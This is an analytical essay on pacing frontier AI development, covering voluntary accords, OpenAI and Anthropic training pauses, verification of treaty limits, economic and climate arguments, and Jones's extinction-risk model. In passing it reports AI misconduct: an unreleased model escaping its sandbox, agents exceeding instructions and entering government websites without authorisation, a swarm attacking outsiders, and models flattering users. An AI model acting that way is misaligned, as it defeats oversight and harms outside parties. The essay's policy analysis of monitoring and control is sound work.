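Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. A company could adopt all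 four without slowing its training of new models.

Trump rejected pacing within days of the essay. He called fears of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On the day he signed the accord, he said of AI that "you're going to have a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump's tone has since changed more than his policy. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

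David Sacks objects that the two leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He also says misbehaving AI is already expensive, because people can sue for the harm it does. Two chief executives added that customers abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha replies that OpenAI's swarm attacked outsiders. This was an externality, a harm to people outside a transaction, so customers had no reason to punish it. Victims can sue only after the damage, and nobody could pay compensation for the worst catastrophes. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

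### How much can one company do alone?

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, as OpenAI has done twice. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

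OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor its models more closely. Automated classifiers now inspect a model's activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to other AI systems to investigate. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones, and said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

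In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

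Anthropic followed with its own delay, moving the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

These cases show that companies can exercise some restraint despite competition, but they also suggest that a company acting alone can do so only briefly. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Mathur notes that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up about half of its lead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, which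 is far longer than any company could delay alone without falling behind.

OpenAI drew the same conclusion. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

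To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of *N* pieces of text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)**

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity is better, and because it is a single number, it would make a convenient threshold.

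But a company could meet a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who outlined the idea, conceded that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but it calculates them from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

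Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei called for a law instead. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That wait could matter, because METR recently found that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows by about half to three-quarters in 60 to 90 days. A law would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But it would need the support of a president who opposes robust regulation, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and it would not bind China.

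### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During the Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded this. The two sides met again in Shenzhen in November. They have agreed on human involvement in military decisions and announced "joint guardrails" for AI, but they haven't defined them.

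A government could honour both the hotline and the military agreement while developing AI at full speed. The hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and the agreement to keep people involved in military decisions limits how armies use AI rather than how capable it becomes. They may still be a useful start. If each government reports its accidents honestly, the other has better evidence about the danger and about whether it can trust its rival, both of which matter in a trust dilemma.

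The talks are also evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that China will refuse any agreement whatever the United States does. But they don't show that China would accept a limit on its most capable models. China hasn't had to decide, because the United States isn't offering to limit its own most capable models.

*America First* examines whether the United States could slow down alone if China would not agree to, starting from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. ChinaTalk's analysis suggested that the answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies and on how long the slowdown lasts.

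### What could inspectors check?

Even if two governments both wanted a limit, each would need to know whether the other was keeping to it. During the Cold War, the superpowers dealt with this problem by banning only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Both superpowers continued testing underground.

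The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to fit missiles with several. So countries can comply with a limit on something countable while the danger it was meant to contain keeps growing.

Amodei offers SALT as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre that is training its successor looks just like one that is answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on what goes into AI research, such as computing power. Some limits would be easier to check than others:

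| Limit | What inspectors could observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Factory output, sales and export licences | Smuggled or relabelled chips |
| Computing power | Large data centres, their electricity use and the chips installed | What the chips are doing, and methods that need fewer of them |
| Public releases | Which models customers can use | Stronger models that a company uses only in-house |
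| Waiting time before a model helps to build its successor | Company records and computer logs, if inspectors can work inside | Work on systems that the company hides from them |
| Speed of recursive self-improvement | Very little from outside | Most of it, unless both sides agree on a measure |

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the missiles that arms treaties limit. They are physical objects, few factories can make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. But they are much smaller than missiles, and smugglers already bring many into China. Compliance with a chip treaty would be easier to check in factories and data centres than at borders, so each country would have to admit the other's inspectors.

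Better research methods would gradually weaken any limit on computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the number of chips needed for a given model each year. After three years, a company with the same chips could train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. To hold capabilities steady, the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate lower limits regularly.

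A limit on releases would be the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But it would do the least to slow frontier development, because it would affect only what reaches the public, while recursive self-improvement happens inside companies.

Evaluators inside companies could close part of this gap by examining training records and seeing which models researchers use. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the regulator, whereas AI companies would invite and hire the evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact their reports. Sacks notes that METR, one possible evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Karpf (2026) adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

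Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised. Even companies with no misconduct to hide have trade secrets to protect. This problem would be much harder to solve between countries, because an inspector who can see enough to verify that a country is obeying a speed limit on AI development may also learn how to build a better model.

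### Critics who want more than pacing

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they are too weak. He expects companies to find ways around reporting rules that have no serious penalties. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, and has a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or how the company would find out in time if it couldn't.

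The AI researcher David Krueger also considers pacing too weak. The objection is strongest if safety research needs more time than the gaps between companies or countries allow. Everyone could then keep to the agreed pace and still build something they could not control.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's answers have varied. In January 2026 he said he would prefer a pause if all his competitors paused, and the highest level of his plan for talks with China is a full pause. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause that included those states would remove that objection. His remaining reasons for opposing one would be his beliefs that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

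An agreement between two countries might also be too narrow. Sinha points out that every measure for slowing China would slow India too. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start work on verification before the next big advance, drawing on experience with arms control between countries that do not trust each other. An international body would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would have wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies, but the United States and China would still have to let it inspect their most valuable technology.

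A stricter treaty could postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to make it safe. It would also delay some of AI's benefits and give up the American lead. Supporters of the race argument would consider losing the lead reason enough to refuse. The lead matters little to people who expect superintelligence to escape control no matter who builds it. Their main question is whether inspectors could catch a cheating country before it built superintelligence.

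## Do profits and economic growth justify speed?

A treaty that postponed superintelligence would also postpone a great deal of income, so companies have a strong motive to oppose one. That motive does not justify speed, just as a brewery's wish to make money does not give anyone a reason to drink more beer. Profit can justify speed only if it benefits people outside the company, including those who own no shares but would still be exposed to the danger.

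Supporters of speed argue that companies owe their investors a return, and that revenue shows customers value what they buy. They also say profits can pay for safety research and keep a careful company influential. Finally, they argue that economic growth raises living standards, which is the most important of these claims and the hardest to assess.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). In the first nine months of the year, the company's revenue was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is also growing, but the company loses far more money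 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026; Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing power | $895 billion | About $750 billion |
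| Value | About $2 trillion on its first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round |
| Stock-market plans | Listed in November 2026 | Hopes to list in 2027 |

These commitments make it expensive to fall behind. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the main reason was the disappointing debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The shortfall gives OpenAI an obvious reason to release a better model soon.

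Many other companies depend on the same bet. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest about twice that in 2026. They think these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railways, highways or telecommunications networks took.

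Individuals also have a lot to gain. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and the company's 5,300 employees together hold about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

### What a company's profits can justify

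Directors of an ordinary company may have a legal duty to put their shareholders' financial interests first. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company.

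Anthropic and OpenAI differ from ordinary corporations because both are public benefit corporations. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. So the law does not force its directors to choose speed over safety. Ordinary shareholders cannot force them either, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors.

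Commercial pressure can still influence the people in charge. Legal experts told NPR that Anthropic might hesitate to delay a risky model if the delay would hurt its share price. The founders could also join with other shareholders to dissolve the trust. But even a strict duty to investors would not justify endangering other people, because buying shares does not give investors a right to impose risks on everyone else.

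The argument from revenue does appeal to the interests of people outside the company. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. Customers usually expect to gain more from a product than they pay for it, so revenue may understate the benefit. But customers can be wrong. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". If he is right, businesses may be paying now to learn how to use AI later, or competition may be forcing them to pass their savings on to customers.

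This revenue comes from models that already exist. It shows that customers want those models, and perhaps that they would pay for better ones. Even if AI is worth what customers pay, the revenue does not measure the harm that a better model might do to people who never bought it.

Amodei links profit to safety more directly. On the day the shares began trading, he said that Anthropic's stronger finances reinforced its resolve to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Safety research does cost money, because it needs well-paid researchers, a lot of computing power and access to the strongest models.

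Money may no longer limit safety research at Anthropic, though. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. Revenue also pays for research that makes models more capable. If extra revenue speeds up capabilities more than safety work, the danger grows. Anthropic warned investors that its use of AI in its own research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

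The remaining argument is that a careful company must stay at the frontier, because if it falls behind, it can no longer study the most dangerous models and competitors have less reason to copy its safety practices. Recent events give this some support, since OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did. Moran reports that Amodei says the goal is to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". But if Anthropic could improve the industry while losing, it would have less need to stay at the frontier.

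The need to keep up also limits how careful a company can be, because it cannot be much slower than its fastest rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. The need to keep up may justify matching competitors' pace, but it does not justify overtaking them, and every company that keeps pace puts more pressure on the rest.

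### Why private and social returns differ

A company can profit from speed even if society as a whole loses. The first company to reach a market takes customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and the rival loses as much as the company gains. In addition, accidents and job losses are externalities, which fall largely on people who neither sell nor buy the product.

Suppose a company can launch a model six months early by skipping some tests. The figures here are invented. Launching early adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The company could pay for only the first $100 billion of damage before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $1 billion.

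| Effect of launching early | For the company | For society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from giving customers something new sooner | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Profit taken from rivals | +$8 billion | 0 |
| Benefit to customers beyond the price they pay | 0 | +$3 billion |
| Expected damage from an accident | −$1 billion | −$10 billion |
| Income lost by workers who have to find new jobs | 0 | −$1 billion |
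| **Total** | **+$9 billion** | **−$6 billion** |

The company gains from launching early as long as the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if that chance is below 0.4%. If the chance is between those figures, even an honest and competent company that follows its financial interests will launch early and make the world worse off.

A lack of insurance, like bankruptcy, can limit what a company would pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that it could not get insurance, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Without insurers, nobody outside the company has a financial reason to check the risk and charge more for recklessness.

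Externalities can also favour speed. Inventors usually keep only part of the value they create, and other companies learn from their work. If the benefit to customers in the table were $20 billion instead of $3 billion, society would gain $11 billion from the early launch, more than the company would. Externalities therefore make companies' profits a poor guide to whether the extra speed is worthwhile, but they do not necessarily mean that companies go too fast.

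### Should society steer AI instead of slowing it?

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security and public policy, thinks people often blame AI for problems that come from the economy around it. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, he imagines a doctor with an AI assistant. The doctor could spend the time saved listening to patients, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. Market incentives determine which happens, since the technology is the same in both cases.

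Schneier therefore wants to steer AI towards public benefit without slowing its improvement or spread. He proposes that governments tax AI profits adequately and redistribute them, enforce antitrust law, make companies pay for their systems' energy use and environmental damage, and give companies duties to people other than their main shareholders. He also wants more AI that isn't built for profit, and points to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using existing public computers.

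This is a good answer to concerns about how the gains are distributed and about some externalities. Even during a pause, the managers in the example could use today's AI to replace the four doctors they fire, whereas taxes and labour law could at least help those doctors. Schneier's argument also weakens the commercial case for speed, because he sees constant retraining at the largest possible scale as a business decision that the technology does not require.

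Changing companies' incentives is a weaker answer to the danger of losing control. A public laboratory with no shareholders could still build a system it could not control. Incentives do affect which technical problems companies solve. Schneier says, for example, that developers train models to flatter users because users like it. Better incentives might lead a company to spend more time on safety. But if researchers need several years to learn how to control a new kind of system, a tax on profits will not provide that time unless it also slows development.

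Schneier also sees China's success with freely downloadable models as a sign that pledges to hold back are futile. This is doubtful because China depends on following American models.

### What the boom has done for the economy so far

Data-centre construction already accounts for a large part of American investment, but its effect on the economy has been modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the construction. He estimates that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026.

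The effect on American growth is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres and their contents had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1% of GDP of that increase, leaving only about 0.3% for American producers. The Federal Reserve responded to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which also held back investment in things like housing.

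The stock-market boom that came with the buildout mattered more than the buildout itself. People spend more when their shares rise. Together, the two booms had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both ended, Furman's simulation shows growth falling by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would hurt but be far milder than a recession. Furman cautions that the simulation uses just one model and is not conclusive.

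These figures measure the effects of spending on AI and exclude anything the AI produces. They weaken the claim that America needs fast AI development to keep its economy going, but they aren't evidence for or against the claim that AI will eventually make people much richer.

Evidence about productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, is more relevant to that claim. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Four Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find small effects on productivity so far and attribute most of its recent rise to causes that predate generative AI. They also find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. This evidence is too limited to show whether AI will reduce labour's share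 of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting gains. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, and businesses took time to reorganise around earlier technologies such as electricity. But if slow adoption explains why the gains have not arrived, developing more advanced AI faster would bring forward only part of them.

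### How much danger is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the spectacular growth that AI might eventually bring. In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes each person's consumption grow at a rate *g* while people use it, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the long-run American rate.

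To compare money with survival, Jones uses the value economists place on a year of life. In the United States this is about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Call this ratio *v*. Using the AI for another year is worth the risk as long as

**δ × v < g**

If the risk is 1% a year, the loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a single percentage point can change the decision.

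As people grow richer, *v* rises, because they have a better life to lose and another dollar does less to improve it. At a risk of 1% a year, they should stop using the AI once *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

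With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have faced a total extinction risk of 4%.

In Jones's second model, all the extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting, first if AI only makes people richer and then if it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

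| What AI does for consumption | γ | Largest acceptable risk, death rate unchanged | Largest acceptable risk, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |

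When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. With γ at 2, if the average American's well-being today is 6, no amount of money can raise it above 7. Compared with staying at 6 forever, reaching 7 at once would be worth a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, once the model discounts later benefits, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

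Longer lives have no such ceiling, because a second century of life, unlike a second million dollars, can add as much as the first. The model discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A lifetime of constant well-being then becomes a third more valuable, which alone would justify a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%. Most of the acceptable risk in the last column therefore comes from longer lives when γ is 2 or 3.

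Giving more weight to the future makes the difference even larger. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. Fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation, so this result depends on counting extra people as a benefit.

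Jones's conclusions about growth depend mostly on γ. Economists usually assume it is above 1. At 1 or below, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Poor people gain more from extra income, so the model implies that they should accept bigger gambles than rich people. But American living standards are already about 50 times those of the least developed countries, so people there could become much richer with technology that already exists.

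The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse, perhaps because no one would be left to rebuild, should accept less risk than the table shows.

Above all, Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, while supporters of pacing want to adopt it later. A one-year delay gives up only one year of the benefits, so the threshold for justifying it is much lower. Applied to this choice, with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, Jones's second model implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.6 points if AI would halve the death rate. These thresholds assume that the AI would be almost safe after the delay. If it would still be dangerous, they are somewhat lower, because the delayed AI is worth less.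 Jones notes that waiting can be the best choice while safety research is still reducing the risk.

### Who is arguing from self-interest?

People who tell the public how dangerous AI is may also have a financial interest in what the public believes. After Amodei proposed pacing, the investor Michael Burry called the idea self-serving, arguing that "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown would help established companies. According to Asianet Newsable, Burry also suggested that talk of danger was useful publicity for a company about to sell shares. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety fears to get rules that favour them.

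Calls for speed invite the same suspicion. Investors have put enormous sums into chips and data centres, and their returns depend on a steady supply of more powerful models. Some have funded campaigns against AI regulation. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American shares since ChatGPT came out. Many people would lose money if AI disappointed, including savers with no strong opinions about it.

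One way to test Burry's theory is to ask whom a proposed rule would hurt. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let their competitors catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect an established company. Licences and audits with high fixed costs could favour Anthropic, because it could afford them more easily than a small rival could. Anthropic's support for limits on the most capable models is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for expensive licences and audits.

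Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in the document Anthropic wrote for investors in its share sale, and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This counts against the theory that talk of extinction is mainly a way to impress investors, because Anthropic should then have made the risk prominent in that document. But it also suggests that a company may say less about danger when it wants to sell shares.

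Companies are more convincing when they give something up than when they make promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training, though only for weeks. Amodei has now promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make models safe and not to bend to business pressure. Keeping that promise will be most convincing if Anthropic is losing customers to a faster rival, since a company in the lead gives up less by waiting.

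People who call for speed could also show that they mean what they say by promising to accept full liability for a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible should be willing to do this, since they would expect the promise to cost them almost nothing. A company that calls the danger imaginary but asks for protection from lawsuits gives the public reason to doubt that it believes this. Still, people can sincerely believe something partly because they profit from believing it, so judging the size of the danger requires evidence other than their sincerity.

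## Does climate change justify speed?

Supporters of faster AI make the modest argument that existing AI can cut emissions from power, transport and industry by more than data centres add. Their much bolder argument is that the world will miss its climate targets anyway, so it should build powerful AI and let it find solutions.

Eric Schmidt argued against constraining AI to meet climate goals on 1 October 2024, at a summit run by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. An interviewer had asked whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and its climate goals. Schmidt answered that people weren't organised to meet the goals, and that "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. The previous month, Sam Altman had published an essay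 that listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs, as Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes.

### What data centres emit

The most detailed estimates come from *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The report estimates that data centres used 416 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Generating that electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. These figures cover everything data centres do, including storing files and streaming video, because nobody knows exactly how much of the work is AI.

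The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) found that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and projected 950 by 2030. The agency's latest outlook puts 2030 use at about 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Electricity use is rising even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. People are using AI more, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

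The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (Singh, 2026) reports that the figure could reach 500 million, or about 1.5% of energy emissions, if AI spreads faster. Emissions depend heavily on where companies build the data centres. The IEA projects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centres, and coal will supply about half for Chinese ones, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. The Trump administration has also pushed to keep old coal plants open to meet data centres' demand, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

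But data centres also help pay for clean energy. Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026. If companies build those reactors, the experience could make later ones cheaper for everyone. For now the reactors are mostly still planned, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants on data-centre sites by 2030.

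### What existing AI could save

The IEA estimated the savings if whole industries adopted AI applications that companies already use. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, for example, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's fuel. Across industry, transport and buildings, widespread adoption would save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or around 4% of the energy sector's emissions. The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might make.

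The IEA warns that no current efforts would produce adoption on that scale. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. They also have fragmented data and worry about privacy and cyberattacks. According to the IEA, policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of global electricity consumption.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate. Nicholas Stern is an economist known for his work on the costs of climate change. The study covers three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and measures savings against a 2035 scenario in which governments keep their announced climate pledges.

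| Sector | What AI would do | Savings in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and, in the ambitious case, as cheap as the originals | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase car sharing, make batteries cheaper and find better places for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
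| **Total** | | **3.2–5.4** |

Stern and colleagues assume that new products follow an S-shaped curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They rate each product on a five-step scale for how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, and convert the ratings into market shares using past adoption of similar products. They then judge how far AI would improve each rating by 2035. The total estimated emissions savings far exceed the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes they expect data centres to emit.

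The result depends on those judgements about what AI will improve. More than half of the highest total comes from people replacing meat and dairy with substitutes. In the ambitious case, these substitutes take 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI's help. The figure for power also looks optimistic. Software cannot increase the amount of sunlight, so most of the extra solar electricity would have to come from power that grids now waste. If a grid wastes 5% of its solar power (a hypothetical figure), recovering all of it would raise output by only about 5%.

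The IEA and Stern estimates overlap less than they seem to. The IEA total covers industry, transport and buildings, while most of the savings in the Stern study come from power generation and food.

### The balance in 2035

The IEA's figures are enough for a rough calculation. Let *D* be data centres' emissions in 2035 in millions of tonnes, *a* the share of the potential savings that companies achieve, and *r* the share of those savings that extra consumption cancels. The net change in emissions is

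**D − 1,400 × a × (1 − r)**

The table uses invented values for *a* and *r*, and all the results are in millions of tonnes.

| Adoption | Savings before rebound | Net change, no rebound (D = 350) | Net change, half of savings lost (D = 350) | Net change, half of savings lost (D = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (a = 1) | 1,400 | −1,050 | −350 | −200 |
| Partial (a = 0.5) | 700 | −350 | 0 | +150 |
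| Low (a = 0.1) | 140 | +210 | +280 | +430 |

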